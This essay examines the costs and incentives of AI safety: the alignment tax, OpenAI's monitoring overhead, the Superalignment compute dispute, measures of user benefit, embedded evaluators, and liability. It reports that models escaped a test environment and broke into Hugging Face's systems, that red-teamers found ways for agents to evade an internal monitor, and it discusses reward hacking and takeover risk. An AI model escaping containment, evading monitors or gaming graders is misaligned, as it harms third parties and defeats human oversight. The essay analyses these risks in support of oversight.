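The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of a safer AI system. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the reference entry *Alignment tax*, people can either persuade developers to accept the tax or try to reduce it. Christiano has mostly tried to reduce it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says he aims for aligned AI that can compete with unaligned AI. If the safer system is much less efficient, careful developers will lose ground to careless ones unless everyone agrees to use it. A very small tax would make that agreement less necessary.

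In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike divided the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs and delay. He measured lost performance by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model always generates two answers and picks the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it generates four answers on a tenth of tasks, the three extra answers add 30 per cent. (Leike gives 40 per cent, which counts the first answer as extra.) He guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost between 5 and 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. Developing InstructGPT took about nine months, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could do something similar in three.

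Leike thought even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because business customers can easily switch to another company's model. A monopolist would also dislike the tax, since a worse product is worth less and delay loses sales. But a laboratory can tolerate a much higher tax on a model it uses only for its own safety research. If that research would otherwise cost 1 per cent as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000 per cent raises the figure to 11 per cent.

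OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The system runs detectors on a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more expensive AI investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI promised not to bill customers for the monitoring and that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

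OpenAI's overhead is twice the tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive, but Leike was discussing products that compete on price, whereas OpenAI's figure applied mainly to training and testing. If the monitored work used a quarter of the company's computing power, the overhead would be 5 per cent of the total.

OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason to pay for better oversight. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August OpenAI found that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, then unreleased. The resulting restrictions moved some computing power to other work. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while those for other models rose by 17.2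 per cent. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), calls for international coordination as well as stronger safeguards. Coordination would put any one company at less of a disadvantage for being careful.

### Better graders and better products

The alignment tax is sometimes negative, meaning that customers prefer the safer system. Leike pointed out that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size. Kenton and colleagues' critic, which reduced reward hacking in mathematics, also slightly raised the model's peak accuracy. A company that wants accurate answers has a commercial reason to pay for such a critic.

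AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* makes a more general case, with ten examples of safety methods that improved performance. It argues that early investment will bring down the cost of others, as happened with precision-guided weapons, which began as million-dollar prototypes and became affordable. AE Studio is a company with a stake in this argument, but the basic point is sound, since few people want a coding assistant that ignores their instructions.

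However, buyers mostly pay to fix errors they notice. Christiano expects many customers to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that seem to do a good job and pass the best audits people can understand. Customers may also dislike safeguards. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and those rivals became more widely used. Leike cautioned that the products also differed in other ways.

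A better grader may make a system look safer than it is, because customers can complain less when the remaining errors are more convincing. An expert audit could reveal this, but customers wouldn't see the result in the product, so the company has less commercial reason to pay for an audit than for an improvement customers will notice.

### Whether oversight research speeds up AI

If oversight research makes AI more profitable, it may also bring dangerous systems sooner. People have mainly debated this over RLHF. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the method was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well and developers had other ways to fix obvious problems.

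A commenter found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, since RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The comparisons by Stiennon and Ouyang and their colleagues also suggest that RLHF was valuable, because labellers preferred the outputs of models trained with it to those of much larger models. But ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, so RLHF doesn't fully explain its success.

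If commercial developers would have adopted RLHF a year later even without the safety researchers' work, the researchers only brought the investment forward by a year. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this as an excuse for work that advances capabilities, and argues that such work does more harm than it appears to. Losing even a year could matter if researchers would have used it to make AI safer.

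Christiano also argued that people who work on RLHF gain engineering skills they will need for later safety methods, and that a field that avoided everything useful would be badly prepared. This is a good reason for some safety researchers to work with commercial training methods, but it does not justify every improvement to them. Better rewards directly help developers train more capable models. Tests for hidden errors probably help less, although developers can also use the results to improve their models.

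### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Shortly before, *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* had counted about 7 people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of roughly 400 staff, and attributed the team's size to a shortage of good researchers rather than reluctance to hire them.

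OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for computing power. In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a report by The New Yorker that the team had received about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

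The wording of the promise makes it hard to say how far OpenAI fell short. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, the team would have been on schedule when it closed. But it couldn't get GPUs in its first year, so it had little reason to count on receiving them in its fourth.

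OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, replied to Leike on X that they were grateful for his work and that safety efforts had to match the stakes of each new model. That summer Altman described the 20 per cent as a commitment to safety work across the company. Such a commitment is much easier to meet, because it could include security and product testing as well as research on supervising future systems.

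The company moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Holmes suggested in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that this might do some good. Researchers who work alongside product teams may have more influence on what the company releases. But the move also makes it harder for outsiders to see how much the company spends on safety research.

In August 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute", according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, but he gave no figure. The 20 per cent overhead for monitoring covers current models and is a share of a different total from the one in OpenAI's promise, so it does not show that the company has now kept that promise. To compare laboratories, outsiders would need each one's spending on monitoring and on research, and its total computing budget.

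### Measuring whether users benefit

Companies could also reward their staff or train their models using measures closer to user benefit than return visits. They could survey users after several months, ask them to look back on particular advice, measure their wellbeing, or have experts judge conversations. Any of these could work better than counting visits but could also become a new proxy goal.

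Long-term surveys miss people who have stopped using a product. Suppose 600 of a chatbot's 1,000 users benefit from it and 400 do not. If half of those 400 leave before the survey, the share of users who benefit rises from 60 to 75 per cent, although the chatbot has helped no one else. A team judged on the survey could improve its results by driving away users who do not benefit.

Surveys are also slow. Suppose that return rates, six-month survey results and user benefit are normally distributed across possible versions of a chatbot, and that benefit has a correlation of 0.3 with return rates and 0.6 with survey results. In the time it takes to test 10 versions with the survey, the company could test 1,000 with return rates. On average, the version with the best return rate would be 0.97 standard deviations above the mean for benefit, while the version with the best survey result would be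 0.92 above it, so the survey's slowness cancels its advantage in accuracy. To save time, the company might train a model to predict survey results from users' first week, and then optimise for those predictions instead.

Later reflection works well when events have shown whether the advice was right, for example when a tax office rejects a return. It works less well for quarrels. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study became more convinced that they were right after agreeable replies, so someone a chatbot talked out of apologising might still praise its advice a month later.

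A company can measure effects on wellbeing more reliably by randomly giving some users a new version and others the old one. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. ChatGPT has more than enough users for this. But a companion chatbot trained to improve users' answers to a loneliness questionnaire might improve them by making users content to see their friends less often. The company could add a question about friends, but the questionnaire would still leave out other things that matter. Average scores would also miss severe harm to a few people.

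Experts may notice harm that users miss, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the GPT-4o update. But experts often disagree, and a model trained to win their approval may learn to impress them instead of helping users. The company also chooses the experts and may prefer lenient ones.

These measures will stay reliable for longer if a company uses them only for audits, not for training or staff bonuses. Repeated audits can still let a harmful version through. If each harmful version has a 10 per cent chance of passing and the company submits ten, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Testing that version again on new users would catch it nine times out of ten, if the two results are independent. But the company has to be willing to look for harm, and any evidence it finds may later help people who sue it.

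### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders may be more willing to look for such evidence, but they need access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

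OpenAI followed in November, when it reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could matter a great deal if the report concerns a model OpenAI is about to release.

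An earlier test at OpenAI shows that access can reveal gaps in oversight. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI used in July 2026 to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began, as METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. In August, two months before METR's report, OpenAI announced that it now monitored all reinforcement learning involving tools for models at least as capable as Sol, a cheaper model than Astra. It is unclear how much the researchers influenced this change, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in.

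Evaluators with this kind of access could also settle disputes like the one over the Superalignment team, if their agreements let them see how a company allocates its computing power. They are less likely to find out whether a chatbot's advice leaves ordinary users better off, since that would take months of research on users.

An evaluator that finds a problem may also be unable to make the company fix it. Bank examiners work for regulators, who can order a bank to change what it does, but METR has no such power over Anthropic or OpenAI. Its reports matter if customers, staff, legislators or courts act on them. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation may worry about losing access, even when the company can't veto what it publishes.

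### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a company pay for harm to other people, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. In the earlier example, each error costs other people $400. The table, which leaves out legal costs, shows how the company's decision changes with the share of those people who recover their losses.

| Share who recover their losses | Firm's average loss per error | Average saving per check | Worth checking at $10? | Worth checking at $7? |
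|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $6.00 | No | No |
| 1 in 10 | $140 | $8.40 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 5 | $180 | $10.80 | Yes | Yes |
| All | $500 | $30.00 | Yes | Yes |

Cheaper checking and liability therefore reinforce each other. At $10 per check, the firm will check only if about one victim in six recovers their losses, but at $7, one in 24 is enough. Even that share may not be reached when users can't judge the quality of the advice, because people rarely sue over harm they haven't noticed. Liability can also discourage a firm from looking for errors if its records would help the people suing it. A court could counter this by treating a failure to test as negligence.

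Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete on their ability to guarantee and insure what AI systems produce, a business they call "Liability-as-a-Service". An insurer that covered the full $500 loss would have to charge at least $50 for each unchecked output and $20 for each checked one. At those prices, a $10 check would save the firm $30 in premiums.

To set those prices, the insurer has to know how often the system is wrong, so somebody still has to pay to find out which of its answers are right. The insurer also faces a larger risk if many clients use the same model. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it will get about ten claims a year and very rarely more than 20. If they all come from one fault in a shared model, it will usually get none, but about once a century it will owe $1 billion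 in one year. An insurer might refuse to cover such faults, or require independent tests first. Evaluators' findings would then affect what a company pays for insurance, or whether it can get any.

Liability gives a company much less reason to prevent the worst disasters. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets and insurance, so it has no financial reason to care about the excess, and nobody could sue after an AI takeover of the kind Christiano fears. A government would have to require precautions in advance and need people who could check that the company had taken them.
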